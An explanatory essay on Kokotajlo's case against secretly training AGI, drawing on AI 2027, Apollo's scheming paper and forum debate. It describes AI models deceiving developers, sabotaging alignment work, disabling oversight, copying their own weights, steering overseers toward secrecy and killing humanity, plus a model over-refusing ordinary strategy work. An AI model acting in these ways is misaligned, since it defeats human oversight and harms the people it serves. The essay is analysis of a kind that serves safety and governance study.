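# Daniel Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

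## The secret path in AI 2027 and why Kokotajlo expects it

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts about AI. On 18 April 2025 he posted an essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, on the group's blog and on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. The essay had been in his drafts for about a year. He predicts that the first company to build AGI will, by default, do so in secret, and argues that this would be dangerous and wrong.

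Kokotajlo uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He sees a good chance that someone will train one before 2030. He worries mostly about the months that follow, when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress accelerates, a process known as an intelligence explosion. He fears that if this happens in secret, a system with the wrong goals could go unnoticed, or the few people in charge could use an obedient one to seize power.

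Two weeks before the essay appeared, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had described such a future month by month in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's web edition warns that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The team aimed for predictive accuracy and wrote of the two endings, "we do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch". The essay therefore criticizes a future that Kokotajlo thinks likely. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

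### Secrecy month by month

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In early 2026, OpenBrain still releases its best model, Agent-1, because competitors have caught up with the previous one. Safety researchers have long treated the ability to automate AI research as the most important danger sign, since it could speed progress beyond what humans can follow. In the scenario, OpenBrain already cites this danger as a reason not to inform the public.

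In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. Its safety team finds that the model might be able to hack into outside servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it tried to. OpenBrain "responsibly" declines to release it. AI 2027 puts the word in scare quotes because the company also wants to keep the model for its research. Agent-2 thus becomes an internal model, one that a company uses itself but has not released. Its full capabilities are known only to a silo, the small group inside the company and the government that is allowed to know about the newest systems. The silo contains 200 OpenBrain staff (including 140 who work on capabilities and 10 on alignment, which means making a system's goals match what its developers intend), 50 officials from the White House, the Pentagon and three other agencies, and several Chinese spies.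 In February, while the American public still has no access to Agent-2, China steals its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model.

In May of the scenario, OpenBrain uses the security clearances required by its Pentagon contract to sideline or fire some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and staff who sympathise with AI safety. It fears that the last group might blow the whistle. One remaining spy keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, much of it simple enough to explain in conversation. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external deployment only, so the institute learns nothing about models used only inside the company.

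By July, the trailing companies have released systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of the model it has been using since March. Outside evaluators get one week with Agent-3-mini before its release. OpenBrain keeps the full Agent-3 in-house, so the public knows that AGI exists but can't see what the most capable model can do.

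In September, OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. It runs 300,000 copies and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain's researchers gather evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The public first learns of Agent-4 from this leak. The delay is only about a month, but in that time OpenBrain makes about four years of progress at the ordinary pace.

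The leak prompts Congress to issue subpoenas and reveals to foreign allies that they have been seeing obsolete models. In response, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, and tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control but is now under government oversight. The scenario's two endings branch at the committee's first big decision.

In the race ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and the worried researchers have nobody left to appeal to. The successor, Agent-5, goes first to powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. By the time the public gets it in 2028, humans have only nominal control, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone.

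In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen vetted outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise. They catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, and the company shuts it down. The new researchers help save the situation, but they join the silo, which still excludes the public. The committee grows to between ten and twenty executives and officials. When the President announces superhuman AI in May 2028, the version released to the public has undisclosed instructions to improve public opinion of AI. At town halls that autumn, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, and he alludes only vaguely to the committee. So even in the hopeful branch, the leak only moves control from the company's leadership to a somewhat larger committee.

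### Why leaders would keep quiet

In April 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it. He offers no data for this figure. He expects leaders to lengthen this gap for AGI and to keep automating their research during it.

Kokotajlo describes the leaders as motivated mostly by fear. They expect publicity to cause a backlash and general chaos, and to spur competitors to race harder. Privately, they might also worry that somebody would shut them down or slow them, so they would rather keep their enemies at home and abroad uninformed. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since its managers hid it from Congress partly for fear that Congress would cut off the money.

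A company with a motive for secrecy may still fail to keep its project secret, since big technology companies leak. Google's Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) and Maven (image analysis for the Pentagon) needed many engineers, and both became public in 2018. Kokotajlo argues that an AGI project would be easier to hide because it needs fewer people, as the AI does much of the work. He also expects companies to get better at walling teams off from one another. In the scenario, losing staff in the May purge likewise does the project only some harm, because so much of the research is automated.

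Kokotajlo allows that secrecy might not be possible if AGI required a kind of training that is inherently hard to conceal, such as learning continuously from millions of customer interactions. He doubts that AGI in the next few years would require this, and says that if he is wrong, "great". Agent-2 in AI 2027 shows how a company might train a system continuously without customer interactions. It gets new weights every day, trained on data that the previous day's version generated and on recordings of paid workers solving long tasks.

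In the LessWrong comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a reader called Tenoke doubted that secrecy would hide much. Tenoke argued that progress is close to predictable and that everyone knows what stands between current systems and AGI: longer tasks, better memory, and fewer hallucinations. If a company is three to nine months ahead, Tenoke reasoned, people can guess that it is ahead on those. This seems right about well-informed observers. Another commenter suggested that people in the industry and investors will basically know what is going on, but that without credible sources everyone else can dismiss it as hype. And in AI 2027, a correct guess about memory or task length would not have told anyone that Agent-4 was sabotaging alignment research, which came out only through a memo from inside the company.

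Competition might also end the secrecy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* thought a sudden explosion unlikely and doubted that isolated actors could cause one in such a competitive field. In *AI 2027*, competition does force OpenBrain to release models in early 2026 and July 2027. Each is good enough to beat rivals' products, but the second is no longer OpenBrain's best model.

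### Why they would tell the President

Kokotajlo expects company leaders to tell one outsider, the White House, and he argues that even leaders working against the interests of all humanity would do so.

1. Suppose the leaders keep the President in the dark and an employee blows the whistle. The White House may take alarm and close the project.
2. Suppose instead that they go to the President first, say that the technology is uniquely dangerous and must stay out of Chinese hands, and ask for help with security. The President is now a participant. When the whistleblower turns up, his first thought will be "Traitor!"
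3. From then on the White House can help to prevent leaks, and can suppress or discredit those that happen anyway.
4. Probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the President's approval.
5. The President cannot evaluate the technical argument that the system is safe, and will hesitate to call in many people who can, because each extra expert is a leak risk. The leaders therefore give up little real independence by telling him.

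Honest leaders have the same incentives, plus some respectable ones. In AI 2027, OpenBrain briefs the administration because hardly anyone else could halt its work. Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too poorly informed. The White House can also cut red tape and hold back competitors. The argument's main strength is that its prediction doesn't depend on anyone's character. The argument also implies that government involvement is a weak safeguard, because it adds very few independent observers.

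The reasoning depends mostly on the second step, which assumes that the President would respond as a partner. Soon after publication, a reader of the AI Futures Project's Substack blog questioned this assumption. The reader thought a lab might now rationally prefer to stay silent and risk discovery, given how the new administration was behaving. An informed administration could keep demanding access for its own ends and threaten the company if it refused. Employees would see the same danger and be less inclined to report to the government, which would make staying silent less risky.

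### The prediction against 2026

A company can keep a model secret by hiding that it exists, what it can do, or the evidence about whether it is safe. It can also deny outsiders access to the model, even if they know about it. Agent-2 is secret in all four ways. After the October leak, the public knows about Agent-4, its abilities and the warning signs, but still cannot use or study it.

In 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from the public without keeping it secret. On 7 April it unveiled Mythos and gave it to a small group of companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) explains that Anthropic considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that a public release would imperil critical infrastructure. Anthropic was therefore withholding its best model as too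 dangerous nine months before OpenBrain does so in the story. But it restricted little besides access, since it told the world that the model existed and advertised the ability that made it dangerous.

The government acted more strangely than either Kokotajlo or his Substack reader had expected. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its software unconditionally, and parts of the government were trying to blacklist the company as a supply chain risk. Yet within ten days of the launch, officials were discussing how to get Mythos for federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). When Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 organisations to the programme, the White House objected. One reported reason was a shortage of computing power, but a spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios'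 *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

In June the administration went beyond objecting and ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to the successor models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. The order came on the 12th, three days after Anthropic announced them. Two weeks later the administration partly relented and let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Albergotti and Smith (2026) noted in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that a new OpenAI model had a limited release on the same day. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both firms, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

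Kokotajlo was right that the executive branch would make decisions alongside the companies, with little involvement from Congress. But he seems to have been wrong about their relationship. He pictured the President conspiring with the companies, whereas the two sides spent the spring quarrelling in the newspapers. The Substack reader's fear that the administration would make demands fits the record better, but the conclusion drawn from it does not, because Anthropic did not respond by hiding its model.

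Mythos is a poor test of Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. His interval starts when a model first has an ability, which may be well before the company announces it, so the launch date alone doesn't show when the interval began. The episode does suggest that his list of motives leaves out the wish to impress customers, investors and recruits, which a company can do by announcing a model too powerful to release. None of this settles what a company would do with AGI in his demanding sense, but everyone involved in the quarrels over who could use Mythos already knew that it existed.

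On 1 July 2026, while the Mythos restrictions were still changing, Cleo Nardo estimated in *Model access for third-parties* that publicly available models would lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. This is the delay before outsiders can use a model, whereas Kokotajlo's similar range is for the delay before they hear of it. Nardo's outsiders are mainly external safety researchers and auditors, who need strong models to do their own work. Companies could hold them back in five ways, listed here in Nardo's order of severity: never releasing the model, releasing it late, adding safeguards that don't bind insiders, pricing it out of reach, or keeping fine-tuning and similar techniques to themselves.

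Nardo expects delays to lengthen, mostly because the government moves slowly and will have more say in releases. But even a constant delay would put outsiders at a growing disadvantage. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up research at time T, and let outsiders be a fixed period d behind. Insiders' advantage is then U(T) divided by U(T − d). This ratio stays the same if U grows exponentially, but increases if the growth rate is itself rising, as it would be in an intelligence explosion. Nardo illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model; the advantages in the last two columns are ratios of those figures.

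| Date and milestone | Insiders' speed-up | Outsiders', 3 months behind | Outsiders', 6 months behind | Advantage at 3 months | Advantage at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, automated coder | 2.8× | about 2× | about 1.5× | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029, AI that outdoes top experts | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 9 | 25 |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 20 | 189 |

Nardo warns that the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. The numbers also come from Kokotajlo's group, so they aren't independent support for his view. The reasoning about the ratio depends only on growth accelerating, and it explains why a lag that hardly mattered in 2025 could matter a great deal later.

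A commenter asked how companies could keep their revenue growing without selling their better models. Nardo saw perhaps a 10 per cent chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale, and suggested that a company could support itself through wider use of existing models, private demonstrations for investors, and special deals with large firms. Nardo was more pessimistic about superhuman AI researchers, the systems that matter most to Kokotajlo's argument, and thought it more likely than not that no company would widely release one until it already had superintelligence.

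## Why secrecy would be unsafe and why it would be unethical

If companies keep superhuman AI researchers to themselves, a small number of insiders will have to judge whether those systems are safe. In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo predicts that the insiders will probably misjudge this, and argues that the insiders themselves would be dangerous even if they judged correctly.

### The safety argument

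The argument has four steps.

1. Only a few dozen people will be responsible for making the newest systems trustworthy and for finding out whether they are.
2. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House appointees will read the reports, and will decide which warnings to heed and which fixes cost too much.
3. Some alignment failures make a system try to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Hurried, largely automated development will probably produce at least a few of these, along with many harmless failures.
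4. Once a system is more capable than people, and they have trusted it with permissions and responsibilities, one such failure can be catastrophic.

Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely result is a broadly superhuman system that is misaligned while the people in charge believe it is aligned.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which the testing group Apollo Research published in the same month as the essay, collects the few public cases of how long insiders have had a model to themselves. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and held back a voice generator for more than a year. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT about six months before ChatGPT came out. Two of these three cases fit Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. The paper also suggests that companies may test internal models less thoroughly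 than released ones, because their reputation with customers is not at stake.

Kokotajlo lists decisions that a small group training AGI in secret might face. One is whether to retrain the system so that people can monitor its high-level thoughts, as engineers might propose, even if retraining would be slow and expensive, would weaken the system, and might not work, and the system probably isn't thinking anything terrible anyway. Another is what to do if the AI's research reaches a conclusion that is very inconvenient for the people in charge. They could retrain the AI until it stops reaching that conclusion, or change what they are doing. A third is whether the AI should always obey its official instructions, or should defy them and alert the public if the leaders become corrupt. Expertise in machine learning would help with the first decision, but it wouldn't qualify anyone to make the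 other two.

Kokotajlo compares these decisions to a scare in the Manhattan Project, when a few physicists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on the planet. After some calculation and argument, they decided the test was safe. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". The example slightly weakens his case because a small secret group got the right answer, but the physicists had well-understood laws to calculate with.

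Kokotajlo uses rockets to illustrate that even good scientific laws aren't always enough to predict how a system will behave. SpaceX has detailed simulations of its Starship, based on physics and decades of measurements, yet by his account each launch blows up somehow. The engineers then correct the simulations and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will acquire in training, and in April 2025 Kokotajlo thought the science of looking inside networks was too young to measure those goals afterwards. A misaligned system might also be harder to learn from than a rocket, because its failure, unlike an explosion, could go unnoticed.

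Stix and colleagues use the word "scheming" for a system that pursues misaligned goals covertly and strategically. They describe how it might arise in a system built to improve AI research. In their example, the system cuts training costs to a third, so its developers give it more resources and autonomy. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks, and people who want to change its objective. Training rewards it for quietly working around them because doing so gets results, and after enough rounds it habitually seeks power and evades oversight. The paper cites experiments from 2024 in which frontier models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, and tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to outside servers. Because these experiments took place in controlled settings, they show that models can scheme, but not how often rushed development would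 produce a model that does.

The paper also estimates how little time people would have to notice. Algorithms now improve about threefold a year, so a year later a developer needs only a third of the computing power for the same performance. If automation raised this to ninefold, a company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, or a normal year's progress every four months.

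A fully public project could also build a system that hides its failures. Secrecy adds to the danger only by limiting how many people look for the failures and how many help decide how to respond. So the safety argument depends on how much the additional people would help.

### Five kinds of misalignment

They would be looking for quite different kinds of failure. In a footnote, Kokotajlo supposes that a system should have certain goals and constraints, and distinguishes five ways this can go wrong. Only the Type 4 example below is his.

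| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system has some goals it shouldn't have and lacks some it should | Developers want honest reports; the system wants reports that get high scores |
| 2 | The system has the right goals but will lose them when circumstances change | It defers to its developers because it believes they know better, which soon stops being true |
| 3 | The goals are stable, but the system's concepts differ from its creators' | It avoids "harm", by which it means anything people complain about |
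| 4 | The goals are exactly as intended, with catastrophic effects that nobody foresaw | An executive's profit-maximising AI decides that killing the executive would maximise profits |
| 5 | Everything works as intended, but the system reflects its creators' vices | Leaders who are careless about risk build a system that gambles with everyone's future |

Kokotajlo expects real cases of Type 4 to be subtler than his example, more like the loopholes lawyers find in a contract long after everyone has signed it. A fully aligned system avoids all five problems. It still reflects its creators' values, but in a way they would endorse even if they were closer to the people they wish they were.

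Outsiders would help with some types more than others. Type 1, which includes systems that only pretend to be aligned, requires technical work on the model itself. Type 5 requires reviewers who don't share the leaders' faults, and a group the leaders picked may include few of them.

His probabilities don't match this list. "Forced to guess", he gives 35% to "Type 0", 15% each to Types 1 and 2, 5% each to Types 3 and 4, maybe 5% to Type 5, and 15% to "type 6". The list has no Type 0 or Type 6, and the figures add up to 95%. Type 6 may be full alignment, which is sixth on the list, and Type 0 may be a kind of misalignment that he removed. In that case, misalignment gets 80% in total. If Type 0 is full alignment instead, the five listed types get 45%, and he doesn't explain what gets the other 15%. The first reading fits better with his statement that misalignment is the most likely outcome.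 On either reading, full alignment gets at most 35%, or 40% if the missing 5% belongs there.

### Whether more reviewers would help

Kokotajlo believes that openness would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to studying the models and checking the companies' safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause unacceptable harm. A calculation that is not in his essay illustrates the possible benefit. If each of n reviewers independently has probability p of spotting a flaw, at least one spots it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

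| Each reviewer's chance of spotting the flaw | 30 reviewers | 300 reviewers | 30,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 95% |

A small team will probably find an obvious flaw by itself. If each reviewer has only a 1% chance of spotting a flaw, a small team will probably miss it, but a group ten times as large will probably find it. For a very subtle flaw, even 300 reviewers barely help, and only the number at the top of Kokotajlo's range makes much difference.

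Real reviewers, however, aren't independent, because they read the same papers and use the same tools. Suppose there is a 40% chance that no existing method can detect the flaw. The middle row then falls to 16% for 30 reviewers and 57% for 300, and adding more reviewers can't raise it above 60%.

Reviewers' chances also depend on their access to models. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo suggests that giving outside safety groups the best internal models might be worth more than increasing their staff tenfold. One commenter there added that studying a model, as opposed to using it for other work, requires more than sending it questions. Researchers may need to retrain it or inspect its internal workings. Even released models can be hard to use. A researcher at Forethought, which studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, found that the public version of Anthropic's Fable blocked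 ordinary strategy work "reasonably often". So if access is restricted, having ten times as many people may add much less than ten times the brainpower.

Leaders may also fail to act on a flaw after it is found. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's own researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and in one ending the committee keeps using it. Kokotajlo acknowledges that even with the openness he wants, the same tiny and biased group would still make the decisions.

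Binding oversight inside a closed project might work better here. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes such oversight for a project under direct US government control, but takes no position on whether that project should exist. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to stop work. The technical teams would need a supermajority of the board to approve their safety case before the project trained a major model, used it internally or gave it new permissions. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the safety methods worked. A separate team would only estimate risk, so that people who wanted to go ahead couldn't bias the estimates. Any worried employee could halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people.

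This design gives somebody the power to say no, which extra reviewers alone don't have. It also avoids a contest in which the least careful company sets the pace. But Congress would have to know about the project and legislate for it, and Kokotajlo expects leaders to hide it from Congress. The board would also depend on a small pool of experts and on what insiders chose to show them. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can write a watertight safety case for very advanced systems before it is possible to train them, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. That would severely test the board, since officials would be telling it that a rival was catching up.

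JMiller, a commenter on the AI Futures Project essay, pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence trying to avoid detection would have reason to keep knowledge of its abilities within a small group. It could steer its overseers towards secrecy, even if they had first favoured openness, and help them get out of earlier promises. Hastings-Woodhouse guards against a narrow version of this by keeping the person who carries out pause orders away from the model, but the board would still be a small group for a very persuasive system to win over. Advice to keep quiet wouldn't prove that a system was misaligned, since an honest one might give the same advice for security reasons. But the risk of manipulation is a good reason to settle the rules on disclosure before anyone has such an adviser.

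### Power after successful alignment

If the insiders get alignment right, Kokotajlo hopes they would hand power to others democratically, but nothing would oblige them to. They could have their AI help them take over the US government, and later the world. Kokotajlo also describes a smaller temptation, in which leaders who have made reckless decisions along the way fear that giving up power would bring a backlash and perhaps a trial, so they ask their AIs how to avoid that. This is easier to believe than a planned coup because it doesn't require anyone to want to be a dictator. Kokotajlo used to think it was enough for good people to reach AGI first, but he now expects events to be chaotic enough to tempt even good people to abuse their power.

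Stix and colleagues explain why a small group might succeed at a coup. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom could refuse or talk, but AI could do most of their work. Regulators might be too slow to respond, and unions would have little leverage over a company with hardly any human workers. If the intelligence explosion came from better software alone, there might be no surge of new hardware for outsiders to notice. Stix and colleagues draw on research by Davidson, Finnveden and colleagues at Forethought for the methods of a coup. Plotters could hack automated military systems, develop weapons in secret, use AIs that follow illegal orders, or paralyse the defence before anyone could organise resistance. Stix and colleagues also describe a slower and possibly unintended route, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for its most important work.

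Apollo and Kokotajlo agree about both dangers but disagree about who should be told. Stix and colleagues want companies to share test results and safety documents with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. A team inside the company would test each system before anyone there used it, and an independent board, which officials might eventually staff, would decide whether to allow its use. This could restrain a rogue executive, but it looks much weaker if the White House is already part of the silo, as Kokotajlo expects, because the officials on the board might answer to one of the people they were meant to watch. Hastings-Woodhouse sets concentration of power aside, except to suggest that the board should rule only on technical safety.

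### Who chooses the goals

Kokotajlo believes there is "a genuine alternative" in which power never becomes so concentrated. Thane Ruthenis replied on LessWrong, "I don't see it."

Ruthenis argues that whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals holds all the power. Developers might make it loyal to humanity, or loyal to themselves and then use it kindly, but either way the outcome depends on their being nice. If they tell the President the truth, the power passes to him. If they set up a public vote, the government might take over the vote, or the result might be close to random. Ruthenis thinks nobody has a way to combine everyone's preferences faithfully on a large scale. The remaining options are to trust a small group, accept the output of an unreliable process, or stop work on superintelligence and enhance human intelligence instead.

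Michael Dickens proposed another option, though he thought it unlikely: the world could pause AI indefinitely, find a robust way to combine preferences, write it into law, and resume once the other safety problems were solved. Ruthenis asked who would carry this out, since governments already ignore many good ideas about governance. Vladimir Nesov questioned whether developers would really choose a superintelligence's goals. The goals might form mostly by themselves, indirectly influenced by all the voices in the training data, and power might be spread out within one superintelligence as it can be within a civilisation. That would take the decision away from the developers, but a system whose goals formed regardless of what anyone intended could easily be a case of Type 1 misalignment.

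Noosphere89 was more pessimistic, and predicted an extreme concentration of power by default if anyone ever builds superintelligence. AIs would coordinate easily, while most people would have no economic role and would be easy to persuade of anything. But Noosphere89 also thought that AIs that just follow instructions could get humanity through the critical period, and that choices made then would strongly influence the eventual outcome. So even on this view, it matters who instructs the AIs and whether anyone is watching the people who do.

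One of Ruthenis's own remarks gives a reason to want publicity, even though Ruthenis seems right that it wouldn't produce a fair way to choose the AI's goals. In a group of idealists and psychopaths, the psychopaths may have to pretend to care about humanity so that the idealists don't gang up on them, and the pretence may end up in the AI's goals. It would be harder to stop pretending in front of the public than in front of a dozen colleagues.

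### The ethical charge

The title of the AI Futures Project essay calls secret training unethical, but Kokotajlo never sets out a moral argument. He uses the word only once more, in a pledge he would like chief executives to make. He does say that a tiny group would take enormous risks and might gain unprecedented power while everyone else was kept uninformed, but readers have to supply the principle that makes this wrong. The obvious one is that nobody may impose a grave risk on other people, or gain the power to rule them, without telling them and giving them some say.

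People live with many risks that nobody asked them about individually, but usually a public body has examined the danger for them. Stix and colleagues give the example of an American company that wants to test-market a new chemical. The company must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical won't pose an unreasonable risk, and it can't expose more people than it said it would. A secret AGI project known to only a few friendly officials would expose everyone to a risk without any comparable check.

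A defender of secrecy could reply that emergencies justify it, as they do in wartime, if disclosure would make a catastrophe more likely. If the facts supported this, it would be a decent answer to the objection that secrecy is unsafe. But it wouldn't justify the rule of a group that took power in secret, even if the group governed well, because the people it governed would never have agreed to it.

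The same principle also requires more than Kokotajlo asks for. He would have the public told about the risk, but not asked whether they accept it, and the same few people would still make the decisions. Another LessWrong commenter objected that any safety programme creates an "elite caste" that can use the technology more or less freely and picks its own successors, while everyone else goes without. That would still be partly true if thousands of approved researchers had access. But a public that knew about the project could at least vote, sue or protest to stop it.

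## What the post proposes and what disclosure would cost

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He believed it would start an intense race, and that the winner would cut corners on safety or use AGI to seize power and resources. In the AI Futures Project essay, he explains why he changed his mind and proposes measures that would make it hard to train AGI without the public knowing.

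### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo's old argument assumed that a company could make the race less intense by keeping quiet about its progress. He now thinks the race is largely happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. He thinks a serious slowdown would require an international agreement to proceed cautiously.

He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is going on, even if the American public doesn't. He again cites the Manhattan Project, whose managers, he writes, hid it from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. In a footnote he adds, without citing a source, that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. He uses the example to argue that a foreign rival with good spies can discover a project that has been kept secret from a country's own legislature.

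One commenter on the AI Futures Project essay suggested that some of the scientists and engineers leaked the secret to a rival power because they wanted to prevent any one country from dictating to all the others. The leak achieved this in a way that telling Congress wouldn't have. If the commenter is right, the more idealistic staff on a secret AGI project might have the same reason to leak abroad.

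The analogy doesn't show that disclosure is harmless. Publication gives everyone all the information at once, whereas spies get only part of it, with some delay, and their government usually keeps it to itself. Kokotajlo answers that he would publish only what does little harm. Most of what Beijing would learn from a company's safety case and a list of what its models can do would be things it had already learned by spying and hacking, or things that don't help anyone race faster. He adds that company leaders and the White House will tend to exaggerate the harm. That seems likely, since secrecy would also spare both some embarrassment.

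### What he would make public

Kokotajlo says he used to think about openness too simplistically. Openness can range from a company publishing its model weights and code to telling nobody outside the silo. He now wants a compromise in which the public knows what the newest systems can do and can watch and criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists would do alignment research on the latest models and criticise the safety case, but terrorists would not get the weights.

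Weights need separate treatment because a company can't withdraw them after release, whereas it can stop answering a researcher's questions at any time. Anthropic makes this point about withdrawal in a statement on open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download, and adds that it is very hard to put guardrails on such models or monitor their use.

Kokotajlo's first measure is a public pledge by chief executives not to carry out an intelligence explosion in secret. They would say that a secret one may not be possible, but that if it is, carrying it out would be unsafe and unethical. The conditional wording is shrewd because an executive who thinks such a project would inevitably leak gives up nothing by signing, and anyone who refuses would have to explain why.

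The other measures would make the promise difficult to break unnoticed. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, or governments could impose them by regulation or executive order. Kokotajlo also endorses four proposals from *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024), which he wrote with Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center. The two still disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but they agreed that transparency had fewer downsides than other regulation and a better chance of wide support.

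| Subject | TIME, October 2024 | Essay, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Tell the public when a company first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one | After models reach a set benchmark score, keep a public leaderboard of the best internal results on all capability measures of interest |
| Intended goals | Publish the document that sets out what goals and principles the model should follow | No separate measure |
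| Safety case | Publish it, with redactions if necessary | Publish it, keep it up to date and welcome public comment |
| Outside access | None | Let at least 10,000 external researchers query every model still in internal use, under heavy monitoring |
| Employees | Protect those who report lawbreaking or extreme risks | Let them post their views on the safety case, including critical ones, without prior vetting |

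The TIME proposals would be easier on companies than a leaderboard, because they would reveal less. A company would disclose that it had reached a capability, but not how, and it could stay anonymous by reporting through the government's AI Safety Institute. A leaderboard shows rivals whose model is ahead, by how much, and at what.

Ball and Kokotajlo give three reasons for publishing a model's intended goals. Users can tell whether odd behaviour is intended, and researchers can collect examples of unintended behaviour. Outsiders may also spot mistakes in the published document, much as they find bugs in open-source code. Ball and Kokotajlo give most weight to the democratic reason that people deserve to know what principles a system follows once it is powerful and used throughout their economy and government.

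Nothing in either list would require a company to publish a record of who uses its models and for what. In a footnote, Kokotajlo asks whether anyone should track this, and he lists requests that would reach the people in charge of an AGI. The military wants help winning the next war, the lawyers want to defeat lawsuits, the security team wants to work out which employees are leaking, and the communications team wants to beat the company's critics. A leaderboard shows what a model can do, and a safety case is an argument that it won't cause a catastrophe. Neither would reveal that executives were using the model to hunt for whistleblowers, which matters a good deal if the worry is concentration of power.

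Kokotajlo is "not confident" in his new view of openness, and even less confident in any particular set of policies. The same small group would make the decisions, though after hearing from a more representative range of people. Ball and Kokotajlo explicitly don't require regulators to approve safety cases, so even devastating public criticism would have force only through embarrassment.

### Whether disclosure would help rivals

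The most detailed challenge in the LessWrong comments concerned American competitors. A sceptical commenter doubted that US companies spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If they don't, the argument that rivals will find out anyway fails for them, and for developers of open models too. The sceptic expected the leaderboard, the outside access and the freedom for employees to speed up other developers considerably, in three ways:

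- Results and staff remarks would point rivals towards the research directions that work.
- Proof of what is possible would help them to raise very large investments.
- They could train their own models on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation.

Learning which experiments to skip would speed up rivals even if they are already trying as hard as they can. This is a weakness in Kokotajlo's reasoning.

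Another commenter replied that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose on its own, but that a rule for all companies needs a different test. The main question is whether American companies would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and disclosure cuts its lead to three. Disclosure would eliminate at least a month of safety work if the company would have spent four of those six months studying its models before continuing, but none if it would have spent all six building faster. The commenter weighed any loss against the chance that credible information would bring in people from outside the industry.

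The sceptic partly accepted this view, agreeing that more transparency would probably increase safety spending. They still had several doubts, though they considered none of them very strong. Shared information might speed up the whole field, although it might also slow it, because companies would invest less in secrets they couldn't keep. Disclosure could also hurt the wrong companies. Ideally, information would flow from the most reckless developers to the more careful ones, not the reverse. But a company that spends heavily on protecting its secrets may also spend heavily on safety, so a disclosure rule would hurt it more than a careless rival whose secrets leak anyway. Finally, the sceptic saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would on balance reduce safety spending, because of public relations, legal questions and arguments about the AI economy.

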